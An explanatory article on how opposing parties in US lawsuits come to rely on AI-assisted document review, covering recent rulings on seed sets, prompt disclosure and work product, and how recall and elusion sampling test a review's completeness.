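# How opponents come to rely on one AI system that neither controls alone

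## What does it take for opponents to rely on one AI system?

Two parties with opposed interests sometimes have to act on the output of the same AI system. This happens most often in lawsuits, where software sorts the documents that one side must hand to the other. It can also happen when disputants let an AI draft the decision in their case, and it would happen if states used a computer to check each other's compliance with an arms treaty. Each side then needs a reason to accept an output that may go against it, from a system its opponent may have chosen, instructed or operated. US courts have dealt with this problem since 2012.

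Suppose a bottling company sues the maker of its pumps, claiming the maker knew the pumps would fail. The pump maker holds a million emails, reports and chat messages, and one of them may be a warning from an engineer. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents. The pump maker is the producing party, because it searches its own documents and hands them over, and the bottler is the requesting party. The bottler's lawyers send written requests, such as one for every message about leaks in a certain model, and a document that falls within a request is called responsive. The pump maker must produce the responsive documents unless a legal protection covers them, such as the privilege for confidential advice from its lawyers. The bottler normally never sees the documents that the pump maker doesn't produce.

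Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that it is typically not feasible to review every email of even one person. Many lawyers therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR). The pump maker's lawyers read a sample of the documents, called the seed set, and label each one responsive or not. The software learns from these labels which of the remaining documents are probably responsive, and ranks or filters them. The lawyers then read the high-ranking documents and leave many of the low-ranking ones unread.

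A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, now often does this work, and it needs no seed set. The lawyers write plain-language instructions (a prompt) about the case and what counts as responsive, and the model applies them to each document. According to Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, TAR presents documents to a lawyer, who makes the decision, while a language model can make the decision itself. In a survey of 559 e-discovery professionals reported by eDiscovery Today (2026), 66.2% used such models for document review, but this figure doesn't show in how many cases they used them.

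In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR would make the final responsiveness calls on 204,444 documents, and that people would check samples from each category. Peck, who was a federal magistrate judge, wrote the first opinion approving TAR in 2012. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), he calls the LinkedIn ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. But the plaintiffs never objected to the tool making the final calls, so the judge did not have to rule on that.

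### What each side wants to know

Before they accept the sorting, the bottler and the pump maker will each want to know whether the result is correct and even-handed, whether their own secrets are safe, and whether the system now running is the one that somebody checked.

Neither company can rely on certification to show that the tool is correct. As of January 2021, Grossman and Cormack knew of no organisation that certified TAR tools. Published trials help somewhat. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran Relativity aiR on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter and compared its choices with those of human reviewers. The tool's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, was 89%, and 85% of the documents it picked were relevant. But the bottler needs to know which documents are in the missing 11%, and whether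 the engineer's warning is one of them. Recall could be the same whether a review missed documents more or less at random or missed the ones that hurt the producing party.

One side can bias the software through the way it labels documents, without tampering with the software itself. If the pump maker's lawyers label messages about "failure" as responsive and messages about "leaks" as irrelevant, the software will learn to pass over leaks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection and competition agency, suspected a similar problem in its case against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter done. The FTC calculated that it would receive about 72,000 in total, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the estimate left out its Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000. According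 to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber's reviewers were marking only about one document in ten as responsive. Uber attributed the low rate to its broad search terms, while the FTC attributed it to overly strict reviewers. Judge Thomas Hixson wrote, "There is no real way to answer that question without data," and ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive.

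A model can also be accurate on every document it receives and still miss the warning, because the warning never reached it. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over its employees' files and gave aiR only the documents that matched. The plaintiffs complained that this step would shrink the pool artificially, but the judge allowed it because they had not shown that any of the strings was deficient. The bottler therefore has to ask whether the whole process is correct, from the company's servers to the final pile, since the AI is only one step in it.

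Secrecy matters more to the pump maker, whose million documents include designs for the next pump, salaries, and letters to its lawyers. The simplest way to reassure the bottler would be to let it look through the discarded pile, but the pump maker wants to prevent that. Its lawyers also have their prompts to protect. US law largely shields a lawyer's preparatory material, called work product, from the opponent, and a prompt that sets out what matters in the case looks much like preparatory material. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product but consider it unsettled whether courts will agree. Hosting is another worry, because Relativity aiR sends the text of documents to a language model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports Relativity's assurance that the service keeps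 no document data and advises checking that assurance against the contract. The bottler has fewer secrets, but if its lawyers helped label documents or draft the prompt, their choices would reveal to the pump maker what they hope to prove.

Opponents also need to know that the system in use is the one that was tested. TAR software changes as lawyers add labels. A language model's behaviour can change when a lawyer rewrites one sentence of the prompt or the vendor moves to a newer version. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, another California case, the parties negotiated a protocol that requires a party using AI to disclose the model's identity and version, where it runs, and all prompts. If that party later changes a prompt, it must send the other side a marked-up copy within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*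 (2026) describes the agreement to disclose prompts as surprising, given the argument that they are protected work product. A producing party is unlikely to agree to much more openness than this, yet the opponent still receives only a statement of which prompt ran and cannot verify from it that the prompt was the one used.

The two companies fear different failures. If the software discards the engineer's warning, the bottler may lose its case, while the pump maker suffers only if someone discovers the gap. If the software releases the designs for the next pump, the pump maker is harmed. The law gives the pump maker some reason to care about missed documents too, though a weaker one than the bottler has. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign to certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. ComplexDiscovery argues that when no human reads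 most of the documents, this inquiry consists of the prompt, the sampling and the validation records. A lawyer who cannot explain those will find the certification hard to defend.

States that check each other's nuclear weapons face the same problem. The host, whose weapon or site is being inspected, fears that the measuring instrument will reveal secrets, while the inspector fears that it will show a false result. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that each fear is fairly easy to address separately, but satisfying both sides at once is difficult because each typically wants to be the last to handle the instrument.

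### Four ways to share control

Opponents can divide control over a system in four ways. One side can run it while the other checks it, a neutral party can run it for both, the two sides can build it together, or they can place it in a sealed environment whose rules neither can change.

In discovery, the producing party usually runs the system. Judges tend to follow the Sedona Principles, a set of guidelines on electronic documents. Under the sixth principle, the party answering a request is best placed to choose its own methods. Judge Peck (2016) applied this principle in *Hyles v. City of New York*, where the plaintiff wanted the city to use technology-assisted review (TAR). According to EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022), Peck agreed that TAR is generally cheaper and better than keyword search but refused to force the city to use it.

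It is therefore only partly true that neither side controls such a system alone, and the balance of control varies a great deal between cases. Three orders from the same federal district in California, all from about one week in the summer of 2026, show this variation. The LinkedIn plaintiffs learned which tool LinkedIn used and how it checked the output, but were refused the error figures. The FTC received 300 of Uber's labelled documents, and the judge might make Uber retrain its software if the labels were bad. The parties in the Cerebras case agreed to show each other every prompt and to accept a ceiling on the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are responsive. The producing party operates the system in all three cases, but they differ in how much it must explain and whether anyone can make it start again.

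Treaty partners are more equal than parties to a lawsuit. MacArthur and colleagues note that either state can veto the design of an instrument, and that today's host will be the inspector on the next visit, which discourages it from abusing its position. A party requesting documents in a lawsuit has no veto and can only complain to a judge. Reciprocity sometimes works in court too, since a discovery protocol generally binds both sides, and a company that insists on keeping its own prompts secret will have to let its opponent do the same. This restrains two companies with a million documents each. It protects a group of customers suing LinkedIn much less, because they have few documents that LinkedIn would need software to sort.

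Opponents can have a neutral party run the system so that neither side controls it. In October 2012 a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, told the two sides in *EORHB v. HOA Holdings* to pick a single discovery company to store both sides' documents, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *Court Instructs Parties to Utilize Predictive Coding* (2012). The idea seems to have been Laster's own. In May 2013 the court dropped the shared-vendor requirement and let the plaintiffs review their documents by traditional methods, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *For Good Cause Shown, Plaintiffs No Longer Required to Utilize Predictive Coding*. For the bottler and the pump maker, a neutral operator would ease the fear of a biased result, but both would then have to worry about whether the operator is competent and keeps their secrets.

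Joint building goes further, because each side knows how the system works. Usually, MacArthur and colleagues write, one party designs and builds an instrument and the other must then satisfy itself that it works. They propose that host and inspector design it together, using only components that both fully understand. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a related design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Litigants take a milder step when they exchange training sets, so that each can see what the other calls responsive. Judge Hixson mentioned this practice in the Uber case as a kind of openness that was missing there.

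A sealed environment needs the least from the people involved once it is running. The usual proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner. The bottler and the pump maker would first have to agree on a model and a prompt. The documents would then go in, only the responsive ones would come out, and neither company could change the rules partway through. A badly written prompt would still work as badly as it would outside the sealed environment, and both companies would depend on the firm that made the chip.

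### Relying on a result without trusting the opponent

The bottler doesn't have to trust the pump maker under any of these arrangements. Philosophers commonly distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives Annette Baier's distinction that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A broken alarm clock, for example, has not betrayed the person who relied on it. Beyond some point, the more a person watches and constrains somebody else, the less that person can be said to trust them. Reliance is compatible with serious doubt, because on Richard Holton's account it only means planning on the supposition that something will happen. The bottler's lawyers can prepare their case on the supposition that the sorting was sound and still think that the pump maker is dishonest.

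Some philosophers would not distinguish trust from reliance this way. On what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone just means seeing little risk in relying on them, so a bottler with good enough tests would trust the pump maker. On either view, an opponent's good faith would not be enough, even if the bottler could be sure of it. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a train-accident case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. They had no motive to hide anything, but they could not tell how much they had missed. A producing party that sincerely reports a thorough search may be just as wrong.

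To rely on the result without trusting it, the bottler needs both a way to test it and someone with the power to change it. If the bottler could inspect a sample but had no judge to go to, it would learn that the review was bad but have no way to get it changed. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had a judge, but the judge would not order LinkedIn to release its error figures unless they first showed a specific deficiency in its production, and they could point only to the size of the document pool. As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the producing party holds the data needed to calculate the elusion rate. The plaintiffs could still look for gaps by comparing the production with other sources, but that is slow and may turn up nothing even when documents are missing. On that record, they were relying mostly on LinkedIn's own quality control and its lawyers' signature.

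The FTC was better off because it had a sample to read and a judge ready to act on it. But Uber's side draws the 300 documents, so the FTC still has to rely on Uber's lawyers to pick them at random and to withhold as privileged only those that really are. If the lawyers cheated, the FTC would be betrayed and not just disappointed, so by Baier's test it places a little trust in them.

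## What must each side show about how the system was trained or instructed?

The 300 documents that Uber had to give the FTC came from its seed set. If reviewers wrongly reject a whole kind of email in the seed set, the software learns to reject that kind wherever it appears, whereas a reviewer who wrongly rejects one email late in a review deprives the other side of only that email.

### How labels teach the software

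TAR products differ in their methods, but a simple one works by counting words. Suppose the pump maker's lawyers label 1,000 emails and mark 100 of them responsive. The word "leak" appears in 40% of the responsive emails (40 of 100) and 2% of the others (18 of 900). Because it is 20 times as common in the responsive emails, the software gives it a large positive weight. A word that is equally common in both groups, such as "Tuesday", gets a weight near zero, and a word that is more common in the other emails, such as "canteen", gets a negative weight. To score a new email, the software adds up the weights of its words, then ranks the emails by score.

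Suppose the lawyers decide that routine maintenance reports fall outside the request, and they move 30 of the 40 "leak" emails to the rejected group. "Leak" now appears in 10 of 70 responsive emails (14%) and 48 of 930 rejected ones (5%). It is less than three times as common among the responsive emails, so its weight drops steeply. An engineer's warning about leaks may then rank below the point where the lawyers stop reading. Nobody has changed the program, and each of the 30 decisions might look defensible on its own.

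The bottler can't detect this by reading what it receives. The production will include the responsive seed documents, and they will look correctly labelled. The misplaced emails are all among the documents labelled non-responsive, which is why requesting parties ask to see that group. The pump maker will object that the bottler has no right to see these documents because, by its account, they are non-responsive.

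Later labels can dilute a bad seed set. Many products keep learning as the lawyers work, an approach called continuous active learning, so the first thousand labels soon become a small part of the total. This helps if the early labels contained careless mistakes, but much less if the reviewers were following too narrow a rule, because they will keep applying it to every new batch.

### From volunteered seed sets to ordered samples

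US courts have never settled whether a producing party must show its seed set. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the sex-discrimination case in which Judge Peck first approved TAR, the employer offered to show the plaintiffs every seed document that wasn't privileged, including the rejected ones. Peck wrote that this openness made it easier for him to approve the method. It also reduced fears about what he called the "so-called 'black box' of the technology". Berman and colleagues cite that phrase as a sign that courts may want some disclosure of prompts too. The employer had good reason to disclose so much because it was asking permission to use an untried tool. The parties in litigation over the diabetes drug Actos went further that year by training the software jointly.

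A year later, Biomet refused to identify its seed set in lawsuits over its hip implants, and Judge Robert Miller declined to order it to. He held that the plaintiffs had no right to irrelevant or privileged documents just because Biomet had used them to teach the software what to ignore. The plaintiffs already had the relevant documents, and he did not think the discovery rules entitled them to learn how Biomet had used those. Still, he warned that an unexplained refusal to cooperate can lead a judge to wonder what a party is hiding, and he urged Biomet to reconsider.

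Peck returned to the question in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between two mining companies, but left it open because the parties had agreed to share documents. He wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit a producing party to use TAR, so companies no longer needed openness to win approval. He also said the training could be checked in other ways. The requesting party could look for gaps in the production, or the producing party could estimate recall at the end and sample the documents the software had rejected. He added that the contents of the seed set matter much less with continuous active learning.

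In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a challenge to the city's housing policy, the plaintiffs complained about how the city's reviewers were labelling documents to train the software. Judge Katharine Parker found no gross negligence in the city's process, but she ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a sample of 300 non-privileged documents. This compromise avoids much of what worried Miller in *Biomet*, because the opponent sees a few hundred irrelevant documents rather than the whole rejected group. The sample is still large enough to reveal a serious error in the labelling rule.

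### FTC v. Uber

Nine years later, on 2 July 2026, Judge Hixson used *Winfield* as his model. The FTC, which had sued over Uber's subscription service, wanted Uber to raise its software's recall target from 75% to 85% and to provide the sample of rejected training documents.

Hixson refused the first request because he considered it impractical to change the target 11 days before Uber's 13 July deadline to finish producing its employees' documents. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that 75% is enough, and a party that wants a higher target would do well to ask before the review starts.

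Uber resisted the second request by arguing that training documents are work product, because a lawyer's labels show how the lawyer thinks about the case. It cited *Winfield*, but Hixson answered that the judge in that case had ordered what the FTC was asking for. According to eDiscovery Today, he wrote that Uber's argument "doesn't make any sense." If rejected documents were protected because handing them over would reveal a lawyer's thinking, accepted documents would be protected for the same reason, and no document review could ever lead to a production.

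Uber could have made the argument more carefully. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's choice of documents for preparing a witness. The documents weren't secret, but the choice showed what the lawyer considered important. A hand-picked seed set might reveal something similar. A random sample of 300 rejects reveals far less, because no lawyer picked them and they come from the group the reviewers thought didn't matter. The sample does show where the reviewers drew the line between responsive and non-responsive documents, but a producing party has to be ready to defend that line anyway.

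The two sides also disagreed about where the sample should come from. Uber preferred the finished model's output, while the FTC wanted the initial seed set, to see whether the labels had been wrong from the beginning. Uber's reviewers had labelled more documents since then, so the seed set might have been out of date. But the share they marked responsive had stayed near 10%, which Hixson took as a sign that they had applied the same standard throughout. Uber could also produce the seed set sample sooner, by 10 July, while a sample of the output would have had to wait until the production was complete.

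A sample of 300 documents can decide such an argument. Suppose the reviewers marked 100 documents in a seed set of 1,000, or 10%, as responsive, and all 100 of those labels are right. The FTC reads 300 of the 900 rejects and finds that 30 are responsive. At that rate, the 900 rejects contain about 90 responsive documents. The seed set then holds about 190 responsive documents, or 19%, and the reviewers missed about 47% of them.

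| Responsive documents found among 300 rejects | Estimated number among all 900 rejects | True share of the seed set that is responsive | Share of responsive documents the labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 10.9% | 8% |
| 15 | 45 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 30 | 90 | 19% | 47% |
| 60 | 180 | 28% | 64% |

The last column rises quickly because the rejected group is nine times the size of the accepted one, so even a modest error rate among the rejects means many missed documents. The estimates are rough. If 30 of 300 are wrong, the error rate for all 900 is probably between about 7% and 14%, and the labels have missed between 39% and 56% of the responsive documents. Uber would find even 39% hard to defend. A sample with only three errors would support Uber's explanation that its search terms were simply broad. Uber could also dispute the FTC's reading of particular documents, but the parties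 would then be arguing in front of the judge about actual emails.

The same example suggests that the FTC lost the less important of its two requests. A recall target is the share of documents the software must find among those the producing party's own reviewers would call responsive. Software that meets a 75% target finds 75 of every 100 such documents, but in the example the reviewers would wrongly reject another 90 responsive documents. The software has found 75 of 190, or 39%. Raising the target to 85% would increase this only to 45%, while correcting the labels and keeping the 75% target would increase it to 75%.

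### When lawyers write a prompt instead

According to Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, LinkedIn's tool had no seed or training set, so an opponent could not have asked for rejected seed documents. With a language model, most of what a tool used to learn from labeled documents goes into the prompt. Both sides also depend on what the vendor's model learned before the case began, which neither chose.

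The pump maker's prompt might describe the lawsuit in a paragraph, list the subjects that count as responsive, and exclude routine maintenance reports. If the bottler's lawyers could read it, they would spot that exclusion within minutes. To find the same mistake in a TAR system, they would need a sample and some statistics. The prompt is also applied the same way to every document, so one careless sentence causes errors throughout the collection, whereas the mistakes of a dozen human reviewers partly cancel out. Both are reasons to disclose the prompt. But the bottler would learn only what the pump maker's lawyers asked for, not how the model would treat an email that is half maintenance report and half warning.

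The argument that defeated Uber doesn't apply to prompts. Uber's documents existed before the lawsuit and would have existed without it. A lawyer writes a prompt for the case, often after interviewing employees and deciding which facts could hurt the client. Berman and colleagues compare such prompts to the written instructions that law firms give to human reviewers, which are work product that opponents generally don't get to see.

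HaystackID's *Prompt Privacy* describes a paper that argues for keeping prompts secret. The paper reports running several refined versions of a prompt through an AI review system. One refinement drew on the insight that a certain pattern in profit margins can signal billing fraud. Another told the system to leave out confidential letters about an equipment supplier's money troubles, which had nothing to do with the case. The paper classes the refinements as fact work product, opinion work product (a lawyer's theories and judgements, which get the strongest protection) and confidential information about third parties. In every example, the opponent still received the responsive documents. The paper argues that the prompts would only reveal the other side's interviews, theories and weak points, and proposes that the producing party instead prove its results by testing them.

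Disclosure could also make the review worse. Suppose an employee has told the pump maker's lawyers that engineers used a nickname for the faulty seal. The lawyers can put the nickname in the prompt and catch messages the model would otherwise miss. If the bottler is going to read the prompt, the lawyers may leave the nickname out. The bottler would then have a prompt that looks complete and a production that lacks the most damaging emails. This is a serious objection to disclosure, but it depends on the lawyers writing a thorough prompt when nobody else can read it, and an opponent has little reason to count on that.

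Courts have begun to protect some prompts. The law firm Dechert cites *Concord* (2025) for the view that prompts and AI settings can be attorney work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a Michigan court protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The defendant argued that the plaintiff had given up the protection by typing the materials into a chatbot. The court disagreed because AI programs are "tools, not persons", and a party loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026), courts still ask their usual questions, including whether someone prepared the material for litigation and whether it reflects a lawyer's or party's thinking.

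A prompt that sorts a production would pass both of those tests, but unlike the material in *Warner*, it also determines which documents the opponent will see. Courts could reasonably protect a lawyer's private notes on the strength of a case, which have no such effect, and still order disclosure of the part of a prompt that defines what counts as responsive, with the lawyer's reasons redacted. Lawyers could make this easier by writing the definition and their reasons separately.

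A third kind of material is the model's own output. For each document, Relativity aiR generates a relevance score, a written explanation of the result, and an argument against that result. Berman and colleagues expect disputes over whether opponents can obtain these outputs. The explanations for a sample of rejected documents might be more useful to a requesting party than the prompt, because they would show how the model had applied it. They would also repeat parts of the prompt, so a party that wants to keep its instructions private has reason to resist disclosing the explanations.

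### Two California cases, one week apart

In *James v. Cerebras*, authors are suing a chip company over language models that they say it trained on pirated books. In early July 2026 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman signed a protocol in which the two sides had agreed to nearly every kind of openness that lawyers usually resist. The protocol has separate rules for search terms, for TAR, and for what it calls AI responsiveness review. A party that chooses the last of these has to disclose much more than its prompts and the name of its model:

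- how it selected the documents that the AI received, including any earlier filtering by search term or date, and which file types the AI couldn't handle;
- who designed, trained and tested the system, and their qualifications;
- the score thresholds it used, and how many documents fell into each category on the first run;
- how often it changed the model or the prompts during the review, and how the results changed.

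People must confirm every decision to withhold a document as privileged and check the system for invented content and misclassification. The party must also keep its prompt logs and give the other side error figures from a sample of the rejected documents.

As an exception, a party may hold back prompts that are genuinely proprietary, but it must list them and let the opposing lawyers inspect them under a confidentiality order. This protects trade secrets from business rivals but does little to protect a lawyer's thinking, which work-product protection is meant to keep from those same opposing lawyers.

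Complying with the terms will take a lot of work. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators (ESI stands for electronically stored information), Twigger points out that lawyers revise prompts constantly and each revision starts a three-day deadline. Vendors also update their tools, sometimes almost daily, and Twigger thinks a party would have to document each change of model. A team with these duties may revise its prompt less often than it should. But the authors' lawyers can object to a bad instruction in the week that Cerebras's lawyers write it, before the model has applied it to all the documents.

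The protocol in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* required far less disclosure. A party had to say only whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, and LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs that and more. The plaintiffs still wanted the error figures and the number of human reviewers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request on 30 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) sets out two independent reasons for her decision. LinkedIn had already done what the protocol required. She also required a specific deficiency, following the general rule that courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands for information about how the other side searched.

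This rule is sensible because almost any search misses something. If a party could demand the records of every search, it could turn a lawsuit about prices into one about software. Each answer would lead to another question, and the richer side could use the process to wear the other down. Arnold & Porter approve of the result because they see generative AI as another tool in a familiar workflow, which courts shouldn't audit more closely than earlier tools.

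A requesting party may need the figures to find the deficiency. Beeler required a specific deficiency before she would order data, but two days later, in the same district, Hixson ordered data to find out whether there was one. The facts partly explain the difference. The LinkedIn plaintiffs relied on the size of the document pool, which does not show whether the tool sorted it correctly. The FTC could point to Uber's 10% rate, which a sample could help to explain. An opponent who knows even one such rate can ask a precise question. This is much harder when the producing party gives only the name of its tool and a general promise of quality control.

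### An expert's prompts

A judge in Connecticut reached the opposite conclusion about prompts, but in a dispute over an expert witness's work. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell over a petroleum storage terminal. CLF's expert witness, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and a research assistant used generative AI to pick out potentially relevant documents from those that Shell and the other defendants had produced. The defendants wanted to know what Oreskes and the assistant had asked the AI. On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for the defendants. He held that an expert's method is open to discovery and that the way Oreskes had narrowed down the documents was part of her method.

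Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes CLF's two defences. The first was that the parties had agreed to shield experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", but Farrish didn't think this wording clearly covered prompts. The second was that CLF had nothing more to disclose, because its team had used search terms and had already handed them over. Farrish found enough evidence to doubt this in a sworn statement by the research assistant, which used the word "prompts". He ordered CLF either to disclose any further prompts and queries or to confirm formally, after a diligent search, that none existed. He warned that he could impose sanctions for a false confirmation.

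District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold while he considers an objection that CLF filed on 2 June. It was still on hold in July 2026, when Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* described the case as a developing issue. CLF argues, among other things, that the rules on experts require less than Farrish demanded and that the defendants never served a formal request. It also maintains that the prompts do not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. Mayer Brown calls the precedent behind the order thin, since the one earlier case that CLF says Farrish cited did not involve an expert.

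Even if Oliver upholds the order, it won't let opponents inspect lawyers' prompts. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reconciles the order with the cases that protect prompts by pointing to the different rules for lawyers and experts. Work-product protection covers a party's confidential preparation, but an expert gives evidence, and the other side may test how the expert arrived at it. The distinction is legally sound but strange from the opponent's position, because Oreskes's team and LinkedIn's lawyers used AI for much the same task, cutting a large collection down to the part that a person would read or receive. Shell already has every document the AI passed over, since they came from the defendants' own files. The LinkedIn plaintiffs have none of the documents that aiR rejected, so they depend far more on the instructions, yet they have less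 right to see them.

### Why agree to more than the rules require?

The federal rules did not require either side in the Cerebras case to disclose its prompts. Twigger, who has practised for about 30 years, would never have agreed to the terms and can only guess why these lawyers did. Cerebras's law firm, Keker, Van Nest & Peters, also leads OpenAI's defence against similar copyright claims. The discovery disputes in those cases were long and expensive, and by Twigger's account OpenAI lost most of them and had to disclose the information anyway. Lawyers who have been through that may prefer to settle the terms at the start, even generous ones, than fight over each item by motion.

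A producing party can benefit from disclosure in other ways. An opponent who has had the prompt since July and said nothing will find it awkward to object to its wording in December, when the review is finished and a second one would cost as much as the first. Disclosure can also prevent demands for more disclosure. Berman and colleagues credit LinkedIn's early, voluntary disclosure with defeating the plaintiffs' request for an audit, much as the employer in *Da Silva Moore* had won approval for TAR by offering its seed set.

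The Cerebras terms are also a smaller concession than they seem. They apply only to a party that chooses to let AI decide what it hands over, so Cerebras can avoid them by using search terms or ordinary TAR, each of which has its own requirements. The protocol states that producing a protected document does not waive the protection in this case or any other, which matters to Cerebras because it may face more lawsuits over the same models. But eDiscovery Today reports this term under the heading of inadvertent production, so it is less certain to cover a prompt that Cerebras handed over on purpose.

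The requesting party is in the best position to ask before anyone has chosen a tool. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) draws this lesson in its title from the LinkedIn ruling, where the plaintiffs were held to a protocol that mentioned TAR but required little detail about it. Early on, neither side knows who will benefit from openness, and a producing party that wants to start quickly has something to trade. Once the review is running, the producing party has much less reason to make concessions, and the requesting party has to bring the judge evidence of a fault. A party with few documents has little to offer beyond a promise not to fight, but that promise may matter a good deal to a company that expects its opponent to contest every step.

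## How can both sides test the results?

A requesting party can test a finished review without seeing the seed set or the prompt. A lawyer who knows the case reads a random sample of the documents, including some that the producing party held back, and counts the mistakes. The FTC's sample from Uber covers only the labels at the start of a review, while a test at the end also catches errors by the software and by the people who read what it selected. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) recommends such tests because it attributes disputes over TAR to a lack of trust. It would have a producing party disclose its process only where the other side needs that to trust the result.

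### Recall, precision, richness and elusion

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 are responsive. A review picks out 90 documents, 80 of them responsive, and discards the other 910. Four measures describe the result:

- Recall = responsive documents found ÷ all responsive documents = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%
- Precision = responsive documents found ÷ all documents picked = 80 ÷ 90 = 89%
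- Richness = all responsive documents ÷ all documents = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%
- Elusion = responsive documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded = 20 ÷ 910 = 2.2%

The bottler cares most about recall, but it can't calculate recall from the documents it receives, because it would also need to know how many relevant documents the pump maker missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the selected pile, however thoroughly, can't put a useful limit on how much is missing from it, so somebody has to sample the discarded pile.

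Lawyers who do sample it often report only the elusion rate, which sounds reassuring because it is nearly always small. The measures are linked by a simple formula:

recall = 1 − (elusion × share of the collection discarded ÷ richness)

In the example, recall is 1 − (2.2% × 91% ÷ 10%), or 80%. The lower the richness, the lower the recall for a given elusion rate. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme case of a collection in which 1% of the documents are responsive. A review that discards every document then has an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero.

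### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Many US lawyers copy a method from an antitrust case about broiler chickens. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, applied it to both sides. Maura Grossman, co-author of the work on elusion above, signed the order as special master, a neutral person whom the court had appointed to help manage the case. The test begins once the producing party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents:

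1. The producing party divides its documents into three piles, which the order calls subcollections. The first holds the documents that the review identified as responsive, the second those that a human reviewer rejected, and the third those that the software excluded, so that nobody read them.
2. It draws a random sample of 500 documents from the first pile, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
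3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels each one as responsive or not. The lawyer works blind, without knowing which pile a document came from or how anyone labelled it before.
4. It gives the requesting party and the special master a table of all 3,000 documents, showing the pile and the new label for each. It also hands over every responsive document in the sample that it had missed, unless the document is privileged.
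5. It estimates recall, and the two sides discuss whether the review is complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can take that decision to the judge.

The estimate comes from scaling each sample up to the size of its pile. Suppose the pump maker tests its review of a million documents this way. The table shows one collection with a fairly high share of responsive documents and another with a low share.

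| Collection | Pile | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Found | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Rich | Rejected by people | 100,000 | 25 of 500 | 5,000 |
| Rich | Discarded by software | 800,000 | 50 of 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse | Found | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Sparse | Rejected by people | 10,000 | 25 of 500 | 500 |
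| Sparse | Discarded by software | 980,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 9,800 |

In the rich collection, the estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 5,000 + 20,000), or about 78%. In the sparse one, it is 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 500 + 9,800), or about 47%. But if the lawyers report only the elusion rate, the software looks better in the sparse collection (1%) than in the rich one (2.5%).

Under the Broiler order, an estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. This standard is less lenient than it may seem, because the estimate depends on one lawyer's labels, and lawyers disagree. Grossman and Cormack say that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each accepts no more than about 70% of what the other accepts. Honest disagreement will therefore lower the estimate for even a very careful review.

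The order also warns that neither a low recall figure nor a high one settles whether a review is adequate. The parties must also consider how new and how important the information in the missed documents is. If the 50 responsive documents in the software's pile are copies of a memo that the bottler already has, the pump maker can reasonably stop. If one of them is the engineer's warning, the pump maker should look for others like it, whatever the recall.

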